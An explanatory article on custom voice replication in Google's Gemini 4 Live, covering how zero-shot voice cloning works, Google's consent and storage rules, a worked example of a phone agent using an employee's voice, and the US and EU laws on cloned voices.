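# Custom voice replication in Google's Gemini 4 Live

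## What Google released in December 2026

Gemini 4 Live is a Google AI model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Google released it on 2 December 2026, together with an interpreting model, Gemini 4 Live Translate. One of the additions lets developers (people and companies that build products on Google's models) have Gemini 4 Live speak in a copy of a particular person's voice. Google calls this custom voice replication. The general term for making synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person is voice cloning.

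Voice cloning starts from a reference recording of the person speaking. Google's earlier products ask for 10 to 30 seconds of audio, and the cloned voice can then speak sentences the person never said. For most of the time Google has offered cloning, those sentences came from a prepared text, such as a narration or dubbing script. Gemini 4 Live can answer questions in the cloned voice.

### Text-to-speech models and real-time voice models

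A text-to-speech model reads a given text aloud. Developers using Google's current models supply the exact transcript, choose a voice and can add notes on style, according to Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*. By default, the model returns an audio file. Developers have fine control over the delivery. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) describes stage directions for single lines, written cues for laughs and sighs, scenes for two speakers and recordings that run for hours.

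A real-time voice model holds a live spoken conversation and generates the wording of its own replies. Developers connect their software to Google's model through an interface called the Gemini Live API. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, which covers Gemini 3.8 Live and older models, describes a connection that stays open while audio streams in both directions. The model can also take in text and one camera image per second, and it can run a Google search or call another program during the conversation. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a directory entry based on Google's own description of the model, lists the same inputs for Gemini 4 Live: audio, images, video and text.

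Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice*, a guide to the same interface, describes what happens when a person interrupts the model. When software detects the person's speech, the server cancels and discards the rest of the answer, along with any pending calls to other programs. The session's history keeps only what the server had already sent.

Developers have looser control over what the voice says because they write standing instructions and the model composes each answer on the spot. Someone who lends their voice to a text-to-speech product can, at least in principle, ask to see the script first, but a real-time voice model has no script to review.

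Two systems can produce a similar effect if one program writes the reply and a text-to-speech model reads it out. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, already supported this in 2025. *Voice cloning*, a setup guide for its conversational agents, described how developers could create a copied voice in the text-to-speech product and then enter its key in the agent's settings. Google restricted access to the feature, but a caller could in principle have heard a cloned voice answering questions more than a year before Gemini 4 Live.

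Google distinguishes the two sorts of model even when they share a name. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of technical summaries, uses "Gemini 3.8 Audio" for four models: Live, Live Extended Thinking, Flash TTS (text-to-speech) and Flash-Lite TTS. So a statement that "Gemini 3.8" can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio is true of Flash TTS but may be false of Live. Claims about Gemini 4 Live need the same care, because much of what Google has published about replication concerns the September 2026 text-to-speech models.

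### Time to first audio

Speed was the main selling point of the December release. Google advertised the time to first audio, which is the delay between the model receiving a request and starting to make a sound. In Google's tests, this fell from more than one second in Gemini 3.8 Live to 0.39 seconds in Gemini 4 Live, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, reported that Google also described the change as a cut of "over 3x". Taken literally, that puts the older model's figure above 1.17 seconds.

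The 0.39 seconds is the wait for the first sound, not the time the model takes to finish a task, as 凤凰网 pointed out. When a request takes several steps, the model can start talking while it works through them in the background, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026). Developers can set how much reasoning the model does before it answers. At the highest setting, Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on Tau Voice V2, a benchmark for voice agents, against 65.1% for its predecessor. More reasoning usually takes more time, so the 79.6% and the 0.39 seconds may not describe the same setting.

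Delay matters for voice cloning because even a close likeness makes for poor conversation if it takes several seconds to respond. Neither McNeal nor 凤凰网 gives a separate figure for replicated voices. The 0.39-second figure may well apply to them too, but Google's published comparison is between two models and doesn't distinguish between kinds of voice.

### From Instant Custom Voice to Gemini 4 Live

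Google Cloud has offered text-to-speech since November 2017, when it released an early test version, according to its *Cloud TTS release notes*. Creating a custom voice used to take more work than it does now. In June 2022, Google Cloud said a new set of stock voices used its Custom Voice technology "without the need to train a unique voice", which implies that customers who wanted their own voice had to train one.

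Instant Custom Voice removed most of that work, needing 10 seconds of audio. Barkley (2025), a product director at Google Cloud, announced it in *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models* on 9 April 2025 as part of Chirp 3, Google's speech model at the time. He suggested using it for call centres, accessible content and brand voices. The post's opening says the feature is in preview, but a later passage describes it as "generally available through an allowlist". Either way, customers needed Google's approval, and Barkley wrote that the vetting included checks on permission to use the voice.

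The instructions also require the speaker's consent. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*, the Chinese-language edition of the guide, requires the customer to make a reference recording and a consent recording, each up to 10 seconds long. In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed statement that they own the voice and agree to Google making a synthetic version of it.

Barkley's post is the best evidence for the launch date, since the Google Cloud release notes have no entry for the launch. Their earliest entry about the feature, dated 18 June 2025, records the addition of Japanese, which brought the total to more than 30 combinations of language and region. In August 2025, Google Cloud began accepting more audio formats and letting customers adjust the pace, pauses and pronunciation of a copied voice.

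On 23 September 2026, the same month it introduced Gemini 3.8 Live, Google released two text-to-speech models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS. Constantin reported that Flash TTS can recreate a voice from a 30-second sample once the voice's owner has supplied a consent recording and Google's system has checked that the recording matches the reference speaker. She doesn't mention this ability in Flash-Lite TTS, although Google aims that model at dubbing and voice agents. *Speech generation*, Google DeepMind's product page for these models, suggests using a copied voice for dubbing, narration and "scaling voice talent", all of which can start from a script.

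Some developers wanted the same for live conversation. A thread on Google's developer forum titled "Gemini 3.8 Live support for Voice Design / custom voices" was last active on 19 October 2026. It had one reply and 376 views, which suggests some interest but not strong demand. Another thread from the same day was about whether a licensed synthetic voice could serve as the reference recording for Flash TTS.

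By 2 November, a month before the release of Gemini 4 Live, Google Cloud supported custom voices in live sessions. Its guide to language and voice had instructions for using them, with sample code for Gemini 3.8 Live. The developer sends a recording of 10 to 20 seconds when the session opens, and the model speaks in that voice until the session ends. Google Cloud said, "There's nothing to upload or train in advance."

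Replication in live conversation therefore did not begin with Gemini 4 Live, although the launch coverage suggests it did. Google Cloud may have added the feature in the two weeks after the developer's October question. Another possibility is that the developer mixed up two services or was asking about the other one. Google distributes its models through both Google Cloud and the Gemini API, which has its own documentation and a testing site called Google AI Studio, and most threads on that forum concern the Gemini API. A feature could be present in one service and missing from the other, which would also explain why the December announcement lists replication as an addition. The thread's title is not enough to show which explanation is correct.

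### What Google announced about replication

Li and Crew (2026) announced the release on Google's blog in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. Chinese reports date the release to 3 December because it was already past midnight in Beijing. Google's one-line summary of the post lists faster audio, live translation, more than 2,000 voices, proactive video and smart glasses, but not voice replication.

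Press coverage said little more about custom voice replication. McNeal wrote that Gemini 4 Live "adds custom voice replication and proactive video for developers". Proactive video lets the model speak unprompted when something changes in front of the camera. AlternativeTo listed the same features in nearly the same words. Both reports indicate that custom voice replication is part of Gemini 4 Live and is for developers.

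*Gemini 4 Live支持自定义音色吗，能不能复刻自己声音？* (赛博工位, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, gives a more specific account. According to the article, replication is open only to projects in the third tier of the Gemini API, requires a spoken consent check, and is not available in Google's consumer products. This is consistent with how Google ran Flash TTS in September. However, the article carries a notice that an AI wrote it from public information, and it cites other news reports for its facts, so its claims need to be checked against Google's own terms.

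The length of the reference recording is one detail that can't be reliably inferred from Google's other products. Instant Custom Voice took up to 10 seconds, Gemini 3.8 Live on Google Cloud takes 10 to 20, and Flash TTS takes 30. Neither McNeal nor AlternativeTo gives a length for Gemini 4 Live.

### Other new voices

Google also released several other voice features that are easy to mistake for cloning. The largest is a library of more than 2,000 preset voices, which McNeal reports is available for both December models in Google AI Studio and the Gemini Live API. Google supplies these voices ready-made, and developers pick one from a list without recording anybody. Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice* guide, in a version written for Gemini 3.8 Live, listed 30 preset voices, such as Kore ("Firm") and Puck ("Upbeat"). The September text-to-speech models already had a library of over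 2,000, so the live models were catching up in this respect.

Ordinary users got a smaller update in the Gemini app, Google's consumer assistant, which gained voices with local accents from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. These too are Google's own voices, and users cannot make them sound like a particular person.

Flash TTS can also design a voice from a written description, without a reference recording. The developer specifies a role, an accent and other characteristics, and the model generates a matching voice. Constantin reports that one of Google's examples is a high-energy DJ from Melbourne. Developers can steer a preset voice in a similar way, by asking for a French accent or a cheerful tone in the standing instructions.

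Gemini 4 Live Translate is harder to classify. It interprets speech across more than 70 languages and is available to the public through the Google Translate app. It now starts in under two seconds, while its predecessor took over three. According to McNeal, Google claims that it has the highest "speaker similarity", a term that normally means how closely the output sounds like the person talking. If the translated speech keeps something of the speaker's voice, it is voice cloning in the broad sense defined above. It is still a separate function from custom voice replication, because it translates what a person is saying, while a replicated voice in Gemini 4 Live speaks words that the model has composed.

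## How a voice is copied and used in live conversation

Google's most detailed instructions for replicating a voice are for its September 2026 text-to-speech models. The procedure for Gemini 4 Live is probably much the same, since developers use all of these models through the Gemini API. But the launch coverage confirms few of the steps for the live model, and Google already runs live replication differently on Google Cloud.

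### Creating the voice

The developer starts with a reference recording. For the September models, Google asks for 30 seconds of "your voice or a voice you have the rights to use" (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*). Recording quality matters a good deal. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sells a similar feature and tells customers to turn off fans and phone notifications because its model copies background noise along with the voice. Venice, which sells access to other companies' models, advises speaking naturally rather than whispering or singing.

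The developer also needs a consent recording, which Google's system checks against the reference recording.

Developers then request the voice, either by hand in Google AI Studio or from their own software, according to Google's text-to-speech guide. They supply both recordings, mark the voice as "replicated" and choose whether Google should store it. Google stores the voice by default and returns a voice ID beginning with "voice_". If the developer turns storage off, Google returns a key beginning with "voicekey_" instead.

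To use the voice, the developer supplies the ID or key in place of a preset voice's name, such as Kore. Both September models accept it, and Google recommends the cheaper one, Flash-Lite TTS, for "reliable voice replication".

In a live session, the developer chooses the voice when setting up the connection, not for each sentence. Google's *Live API の構成オプション*, a Japanese-language guide from July 2026, shows developers entering the name of a preset voice in the session's speech settings. If they leave the setting blank, the session uses a voice called Puck.

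Gemini 4 Live may accept a voice ID in the same place, as Google's competitors already do. xAI lets customers pass one ID to either its text-to-speech service or a real-time session, and OpenAI lets them use a voice made from a recording in both its text-to-speech product and GPT-Live, its model for spoken conversation. Or Gemini 4 Live may need a fresh sample each time a session opens, as Gemini 3.8 Live does on Google Cloud. McNeal doesn't say which.

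Google's documentation doesn't settle the matter. In September, Google listed its guide to the feature, *Voice replication*, under text-to-speech and not under the Live API. Gemini 4 Live came out more than two months later, so the listing is weak evidence about the new model.

### How long a copied voice lasts

Google stores up to 200 custom voices per project, the account workspace from which a developer sends requests. This limit includes voices designed from a written description. Google deletes a stored voice after a year without use. Generating speech with the voice or basing a modified voice on it restarts the year.

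A key lasts seven days, and the developer has to keep track of it. Keys suit a product that copies voices for many customers, such as a dubbing app, because it would soon reach the limit of 200 stored voices. Google's guide doesn't explain what a key contains. It could be an encoded description of the voice or a pointer to data that Google holds for a week, so people can't tell from the guide where their voice data is kept.

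| Detail | September text-to-speech models | Gemini 4 Live |
|---|---|---|
| Reference recording | 30 seconds | Length unconfirmed |
| Consent recording | Required | Required, according to 赛博工位 |
| Stored voices | 200 per project, deleted after a year without use | Unconfirmed |
| Key held by the developer | Lapses after seven days | Unconfirmed |
| Choosing the voice | ID or key in each request | Probably once per session |

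The claim that Gemini 4 Live requires consent relies on an AI-written article from 赛博工位, which is poor evidence by itself. Still, it would be surprising if Google had dropped a check it introduced ten weeks earlier. It is less clear whether the storage limits apply. They are set per project, not per model, so they would carry over if Gemini 4 Live uses the same store of voices. If it takes a new sample for each session, there may be nothing to store.

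### How a model copies a voice from a short sample

Google's developer guides don't describe the architecture of its speech models. Published systems from other companies are similar enough to show, in general, how a model can copy a voice and use it in live conversation.

The first step is to turn sound into a form a language model can process. Digital audio is a long list of measurements, often 24,000 per second. A program called a neural codec compresses these measurements into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, much as a text model breaks writing into words and parts of words. A matching decoder turns the tokens back into sound.

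*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, a January 2023 paper by Chengyi Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, described VALL-E, an early system built on this idea. The codec turned each second of audio into 75 frames of eight tokens, or 600 tokens in total, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first token in a frame gave a rough version of the sound, and the other seven refined it.

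Generating speech then becomes a matter of predicting tokens. In simplified form, the model estimates

P(speech) = P(c₁ | text, sample) × P(c₂ | c₁, text, sample) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂, text, sample) × …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the successive tokens of the new speech, "text" is what the voice should say and "sample" is the reference recording. The text determines the words and the sample determines who seems to be speaking them. VALL-E used this step-by-step prediction for the first token of each frame, and a second network filled in the other seven.

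VALL-E needed only a three-second sample of a voice, or 1,800 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. In recordings like these, the speaker rarely changes from one moment to the next, so a model that learns to predict how speech continues also learns to keep the voice the same. It can therefore continue a three-second sample in the same voice, even if the sample comes from someone who was not in the training data.

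In Wang and colleagues' tests, listeners rated the likeness of VALL-E's copies at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for real recordings of the same people and 3.45 for an earlier system. VALL-E sometimes skipped or repeated words, and it did worse with accents that were rare in its training data, which came from audiobooks.

Later systems often add a separate representation of the speaker. In the 2025 paper *MiniMax-Speech*, Bowen Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company MiniMax used a speaker encoder, a network that reduces the reference recording to a compact numerical summary of the voice. They trained it together with the speech generator, so it learned to keep the information that helped the generator reproduce a speaker. Their codec used 25 tokens per second, so the model had far fewer to predict. The encoder doesn't need a transcript of the sample, which makes it easier to copy a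 voice from one language and use it in another.

The same approach works in live conversation. In early 2026, Rajarshi Roy and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia described PersonaPlex, a real-time voice model. Before a conversation starts, the developer gives the model a written description of its role and a voice sample. The model then listens and speaks in that role and voice. PersonaPlex is close to what Google has announced for Gemini 4 Live, and it shows that one model can generate its own replies while imitating a particular speaker.

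None of these systems has to be retrained for each new person, an approach engineers call zero-shot cloning. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, and only the sample or a summary of it holds the information about the person's voice. Venice says that one of the models it offers reads the reference audio each time it generates speech, and that "No persistent voice template is created."

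Google's models appear to work in a similar way. Gemini 3.8 Live on Google Cloud can speak in a new voice as soon as a session opens, which leaves no time for training. Google also says the September models "anchor on the audio reference first", and warns against adding instructions meant to keep the voice steady because the extra text makes it more likely to drift. This is consistent with a model using the sample as it generates speech, but doesn't show whether Google uses a speaker encoder, the sample's own tokens or both.

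### What the copy includes

The most reliable part of the copy is timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when they say the same word at the same pitch. The copy also tends to pick up the person's usual pitch, accent and some of their rhythm, but less reliably, because a few seconds of speech may contain little evidence of them. An accent may show clearly in a few vowels, and if the sample lacks them, the model has to guess. Venice therefore suggests a longer recording when a voice has distinctive pacing, accent or tone.

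The model cannot reliably separate a person's voice from the circumstances of the recording. VALL-E reproduced the speaker's mood and the acoustics of the room as well as the voice. A sample recorded by a tired employee in an echoing office may produce a customer service agent that always sounds tired and always has that echo.

A reference recording contains perhaps 70 words, far too few to capture a person's knowledge or habits of phrase, such as how they tell a story, which words they avoid or what they call their sister. The text-to-speech models aren't designed to reproduce any of this. Google advises developers who want natural results to write hesitations such as "oh uh yeah" into the script.

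A developer using Gemini 4 Live could add a person's favourite expressions or facts about their life to the standing instructions, but would have to find them somewhere other than the voice sample. So a copy may sound right to a close friend but still use phrases the friend has never heard the real person say.

### A chain of models or a single one

In the older method of holding a conversation in a copied voice, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. A real-time voice model does all of this itself. Panaversity's *Gemini Live Fundamentals*, a course page on an earlier Google model, notes that a single model can respond to the caller's tone, pace and emotion. The older method usually loses these when it converts speech to text.

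The main practical difference is delay. In the table below, the 390 milliseconds is Google's figure for Gemini 4 Live's time to first audio. The other figures are illustrative and are based on a 40-word reply, or about 15 seconds of speech.

| Stage (milliseconds) | Chain that waits for the full reply | Chain that passes text on in pieces | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the caller has finished | 300 | 300 | 300 |
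| Finishing the transcript | 100 | 100 | None |
| Writing the reply | 1,250 | 350 | Included below |
| Producing the first sound | 1,500 | 250 | 390 |
| Network | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 3,250 | 1,100 | 740 |

Most of the improvement comes from starting each step before the previous one finishes. In the slow chain, the language model must finish all 40 words before the text-to-speech model starts, and the caller hears nothing until the whole recording is ready. Google advises developers who build chains to send text to the speech model as it arrives and to split long answers into shorter ones. With these changes, the chain in the example is about a third of a second slower than the single model. Callers might notice the delay but could still hold a conversation.

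Other delays affect both designs equally. If the agent has to look up an order in a slow database, the caller waits in either design. The 300 milliseconds for deciding that the caller has finished is also partly a choice, because a shorter wait makes the agent more likely to interrupt someone who has only paused.

A chain produces the reply as text before anyone hears it, so a company can filter it first. This is especially useful with a copied voice, because the filter can block a sentence that the voice's owner wouldn't want to be heard saying. Filtering takes time, though, and would use up some of the speed gained by working in pieces. With a single model, the company depends more on its standing instructions, because the audio may be playing before a separate program can check the words.

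The chain is also the safer choice for a developer who needs exact specifications. Google recommends Flash-Lite TTS for conversational agents built this way and has published that model's storage limits and voice ID format.

### Preset, designed and translated voices

Replication requires a recording from the developer, unlike Google's ready-made presets. "Custom voice" is a vaguer term that can also refer to a voice that doesn't copy a real person.

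According to Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Audio*, developers can design a voice from a written description, specifying its age, pitch and texture. That page restricts the feature to Flash TTS, while Google's developer guide also lists it for Flash-Lite, so one of them is probably out of date. Google is also preparing voice design for ordinary users of the Gemini app. Keverenge and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* that people would describe the accent, tone and speed they want, or press "Surprise me". Users would type a description rather than upload a recording, so this would not be the cloning that the headline might suggest.

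OpenAI, which lets customers either copy a voice or describe a new one, asks for a consent recording only when they copy. This is reasonable, since a description like "warm, elderly, slight Welsh accent" fits thousands of people. It is less reasonable when a customer writes the description with one famous person in mind, although words alone don't reproduce an individual's timbre well.

In Google's system, the IDs of replicated and designed voices both begin with "voice_", so an engineer can't tell from an ID alone whether the voice belongs to a real person. The engineer can check by requesting a list of the project's voices, which can be filtered by type. Both types count towards the limit of 200.

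Live translation is closer to replication because it imitates a real speaker. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the company's June 2026 translation model kept the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, and translated continuously without waiting for the speaker to finish. Google DeepMind says its current translation model also keeps the speaker's tone and rhythm. Neither description mentions timbre, so the output may match how a person talks without fully copying their voice.

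Translation also needs the speaker to be talking at the time, while the owner of a replicated voice doesn't need to be present.

### Giving a telephone agent an employee's voice

The uses 赛博工位 suggests for the new feature include branded customer service and copying a teacher's voice for a study assistant. For example, a company that repairs kitchen appliances might want its telephone agent to sound like Ruth, who has answered its phones for years and agrees to have her voice copied.

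She records 30 seconds of ordinary speech in a quiet room. She talks as she would to a customer, rather than reading from a list in a flat voice, because the copy will pick up her mood. She then makes the consent recording. The exact wording for Gemini 4 Live is unconfirmed, but it is probably similar to the statement Microsoft requires for its own custom voices. In that statement, the speaker gives their name, names the company and says they know the company will use recordings of their voice to create and use a synthetic version. Microsoft requires the statement to be in the same language as the voice samples.

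An engineer at the company uploads both recordings. If they pass Google's check, the engineer receives a voice ID and adds it to the agent's settings, along with standing instructions covering the company's opening hours, how to change a booking and when to pass a call to a human. If the company builds a chain with the September models, the engineer can also request audio in the compressed formats that telephone networks use. Telephone audio carries less detail than a studio recording, so it hides some flaws in the copy.

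A customer calls to ask why nobody has come to fix her dishwasher. The model checks the booking system, finds that the engineer is running late and offers a new time on Thursday. The customer hears this in Ruth's voice, though Ruth has never heard of her and may be on holiday. If ten other people call at the same time, the company can open a session for each, and all of them can hear Ruth's voice.

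Some callers will know Ruth, and one might ask how her knee is after the operation. The reference recording contains nothing about her knee, so the model may reply vaguely or invent an answer unless its instructions cover such questions. The company can avoid this by having the agent introduce itself as an automated assistant that uses Ruth's voice, and by instructing it not to answer personal questions as if it were her.

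Problems are more likely when Ruth leaves the company. If Google's storage rules for the September models also apply here, her voice expires only after a year without use, so a busy telephone line would keep it indefinitely. If the company chose a seven-day key, it would have to renew the copy every week, but it's unclear from the guide whether Ruth would have to record her consent again or the company could reuse the old recording. Either way, the time limits give her little protection against an employer that wants to keep using her voice. She would do better to agree in writing, before she records anything, on what the agent may say and when the company must stop using the copy.

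## Who may use it: access, terms and law

Ruth's written agreement with her employer would settle only part of what the company may do with her voice. Google decides which accounts can use custom voice replication, and its terms restrict how they use it. The company also has legal duties to people who have signed nothing, such as customers who answer the phone. Even if Ruth has agreed and Google's software has accepted her recordings, an unwanted sales call in her voice may be illegal.

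### Which accounts can copy a voice

Voice replication in Gemini 4 Live is open to projects in Tier 3, the highest of Google's project tiers, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Live系列语音模型* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the launch. The AI-written article from 赛博工位 gives the same restriction in similar words and credits it to a report on Sohu, a Chinese portal. These reports probably all draw on one source, most likely Google's announcement, so they count as one piece of evidence.

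Google's developer pages from September don't confirm the Tier 3 restriction. *Rate limits*, which defines the tiers, covers how much a project can use the models and doesn't mention voices. The guide to the September text-to-speech models gives storage limits for copied voices but no minimum tier. Both pages are older than Gemini 4 Live, so the restriction could be new. It is probably correct, but the evidence for it comes from secondary reports.

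The tiers themselves are well documented:

| Project tier | How a project qualifies | Spending limit per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Active project or free trial | Not applicable |
| Tier 1 | Active billing account | $10 |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $50 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $200 |

Google counts everything a billing account has paid for Google Cloud services toward the $1,000 required for Tier 3, so a company that has stored its files there for years may already be in Tier 3 without having used Gemini. A new customer has to wait 30 days however much it spends. Once the account meets both requirements, Google upgrades the project automatically, usually within ten minutes, though in rare cases it refuses. Because the spending belongs to the billing account, a company that already qualifies could probably open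 a new project and have it in Tier 3 almost immediately.

This is a looser control than the individual vetting Google used for Instant Custom Voice in 2025. The published criteria for Tier 3 concern payment history, so Google relies on the consent recording to check whose voice a customer plans to copy.

Some practical details are still unconfirmed. IT之家 reports that Google is gradually opening both December models in AI Studio and the Live API, but does not call them previews. Preview status would matter to businesses because Google sets stricter usage limits for preview models. The report gives no price for the model or a copied voice, and mentions no countries where replication is unavailable. The Gemini API has not been available in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, so many readers of the Chinese launch reports could not officially use the feature.

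Consumers can't copy a voice, although they can use the model in the Gemini app and in Search, as McNeal reported. In the code of an unreleased feature, Keverenge and AssembleDebug found labels for a "Create a voice" option, which would design voices rather than copy them, but they could not switch it on. The option may never appear, since Google never released the sliders for the assistant's speed and warmth that they had found the same way in July. IT之家 reports that a version of Gemini 4 Live for businesses is due soon but doesn't mention whether it will include replication.

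### What Google's terms allow

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, in the version dated 17 December 2024, prohibits users of its models from impersonating a person, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure. Users also may not pass off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive, or use someone's biometric data without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

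The impersonation rule mainly protects the listener. Even though Ruth has agreed to the copying, the company may be breaking the policy if a customer asks "Is that Ruth?" and the agent says yes. A comedian's clearly labelled imitation of a politician might well satisfy the impersonation rule, but the comedian could not honestly get the voice through Google's system without a consent recording from the politician.

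Developers are also responsible for the speaker's rights. Google's general terms for developers require them to hold the necessary rights in whatever they submit, including any they need from their own users. Business customers agree to cover Google's losses from claims over that material. If a speaker sued Google over an unauthorised copy of their voice, Google could try to recover the cost from the developer. This protects Google more than the speaker, especially if the developer has disappeared or has no money.

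These terms are a contract between Google and the developer. Ruth and the customers are not parties to it, so they normally can't enforce it. They can complain to Google, which may suspend the developer's account.

Google's Gemini API terms have also barred developers from using the API in services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. 赛博工位 suggests, among other uses, a study assistant with a teacher's voice. A university could offer one, but a secondary school probably could not.

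It is unclear how long Google keeps the original recordings. The deletion dates in its text-to-speech guide apply only to the copied voice, not to the reference recording or the consent recording. Google has said it keeps prompts and responses from the Gemini API for 55 days to check for abuse, and doesn't use those from paid accounts to improve its products. If it treats voice recordings as prompts, it may delete them on the same schedule, but it would have a good reason to keep a consent recording as long as the voice exists, as proof that the speaker agreed.

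Ruth can't easily find out which of these happens, because the stored voice belongs to her employer's project. The employer probably also has copies of the recordings. Her written agreement should therefore cover the files as well as the voice, and name the person who has to delete them.

### Which laws apply

Suppose Ruth's employer, the US appliance repair company from the earlier example, now wants its agent to phone customers as well as answer their calls. The company is both the developer and the caller. If it hired a software firm to build the agent, the developer and the caller would be separate businesses with different duties.

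| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruling on AI voices | The caller | Consent from the person called | Yes, since February 2024 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Anyone using the voice, and makers of some cloning tools | Permission from the voice's owner | Yes, since July 2024 |
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | Companies that collect voiceprints, possibly both Google and the developer | Written notice, a written release and a deletion schedule | Yes, since 2008 |
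| NO FAKES Act | People who publish unauthorised copies, makers of some tools, and online platforms | Permission from the person copied | No, apparently still a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Google, the developer and the company using the agent | Marking of generated audio, and disclosure to listeners | Yes, since August 2026 |

### Consent from the person called

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC, which regulates US telephone networks, ruled that this covers AI-generated voices, including cloned ones. The ruling took effect immediately because it interpreted an existing law. It applies to whoever makes the call, so Google would not normally be liable just for supplying the model.

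The kind of consent the company needs depends on why it is calling. If the agent calls to say that the engineer will be late, the customer must have given prior consent, but the FCC has generally accepted that people do so when they give a business their number for that purpose. If the agent calls to sell an annual service plan, the FCC's rules require the customer's signed, written agreement to receive automated sales calls. An electronic signature is enough, and the company can't make this agreement a condition of repairing the dishwasher.

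Ruth's consent allows the company to use her voice, but it doesn't replace a customer's consent to receive a call.

The agent must also name the company at the start of the call and give a telephone number. On a sales call, it must offer, within two seconds of naming the company, an automated way to refuse further calls. If the customer opts out, the company must comply within ten business days.

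Customers can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and a court can triple the amount if the company broke the law wilfully or knowingly. A thousand sales calls without proper consent could cost $500,000, or $1.5 million at the higher rate. An agent that can hold many conversations at once could make that many calls in an afternoon. This is probably the company's largest legal risk, and it would be the same with one of Google's preset voices.

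Two court decisions have made the FCC's position less secure. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore decide that the law doesn't cover cloned voices, though that seems unlikely, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The requirement for written consent is more vulnerable, because in February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that spoken consent is enough even for sales calls. A company that calls customers across the country would still be wise to get written consent.

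The 2024 ruling doesn't require the agent to disclose that it is an AI. The FCC proposed such a rule in August 2024, but a proposal has no legal force. Some states have their own requirements. In Utah, for example, a business must tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask.

These restrictions apply to calls the company makes, so when the customer rang about her dishwasher, the company didn't need her consent under the 1991 law to answer in Ruth's voice.

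### The rights of the voice's owner

State law gives Ruth most of her protection. Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, added voices to an older law on the commercial use of people's names and likenesses. Legislators had musicians in mind, but the act protects everyone. It covers any sound, real recording or simulation, that listeners can readily identify as a particular person. Someone who knowingly makes such a voice available to the public without permission can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

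If the law applies to Ruth, her permission protects the company for as long as it lasts. But if she allowed the company to use her voice only while she worked there, and it kept using her voice after she left, she could ask a court to stop it and to award her damages and a share of its profits. The result would depend on the wording of her permission, so a vague agreement would weaken her claim.

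The ELVIS Act can also apply to companies that supply cloning tools, but only if the tool's main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Gemini 4 Live has many other uses and reportedly requires consent for replication, so Google is probably not liable under this provision. A website that offers imitations of famous singers without their permission would be much more likely to be liable.

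California law addresses a problem closer to Ruth's. Since January 2025, an employer cannot enforce a contract term that lets it use a digital copy of someone's voice in place of their own work unless the term includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The rule applies when the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. A line in Ruth's employment contract granting "all rights in your voice" would probably fail this test.

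Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of data from a person's body, including voiceprints, but doesn't define "voiceprint". A set of measurements that can identify the speaker probably counts as one, but an ordinary recording usually doesn't.

Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data once the original purpose has ended or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Until the law changed in August 2024, they could in theory claim these amounts for each scan.

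It is unclear whether copying a voice involves a voiceprint. A speaker encoder's numerical summary of a voice resembles one, but its purpose is to reproduce the voice, not to recognise its owner. A claimant would have a stronger argument about Google's consent check, which compares two recordings to decide whether the same person made them. The check may therefore create more legal risk in Illinois than the copying does. Google runs the comparison and the company using the service collects the recordings, so a claimant might sue both.

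Customers could also bring claims, since the agent listens to them. In 2022 a federal judge allowed part of a customer's case against McDonald's to proceed, finding it plausible that the company's AI order-taker at an Illinois drive-through had collected his voiceprint. The judge did not decide whether it had. An agent that works out what customers want without analysing who they are is less exposed to such claims.

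If the Act covers copied voices, it would help Ruth more than Google's storage rules do. The company would have to delete her voice within three years of its last dealings with her, even if the telephone line still depended on it.

There is no equivalent federal right yet. The NO FAKES Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone control over realistic digital copies of their voice and face. People who knowingly published unauthorised copies would be liable, as would companies whose products exist mainly to make them. Online platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint. Ruth would benefit because a licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years and would have to describe the intended uses.

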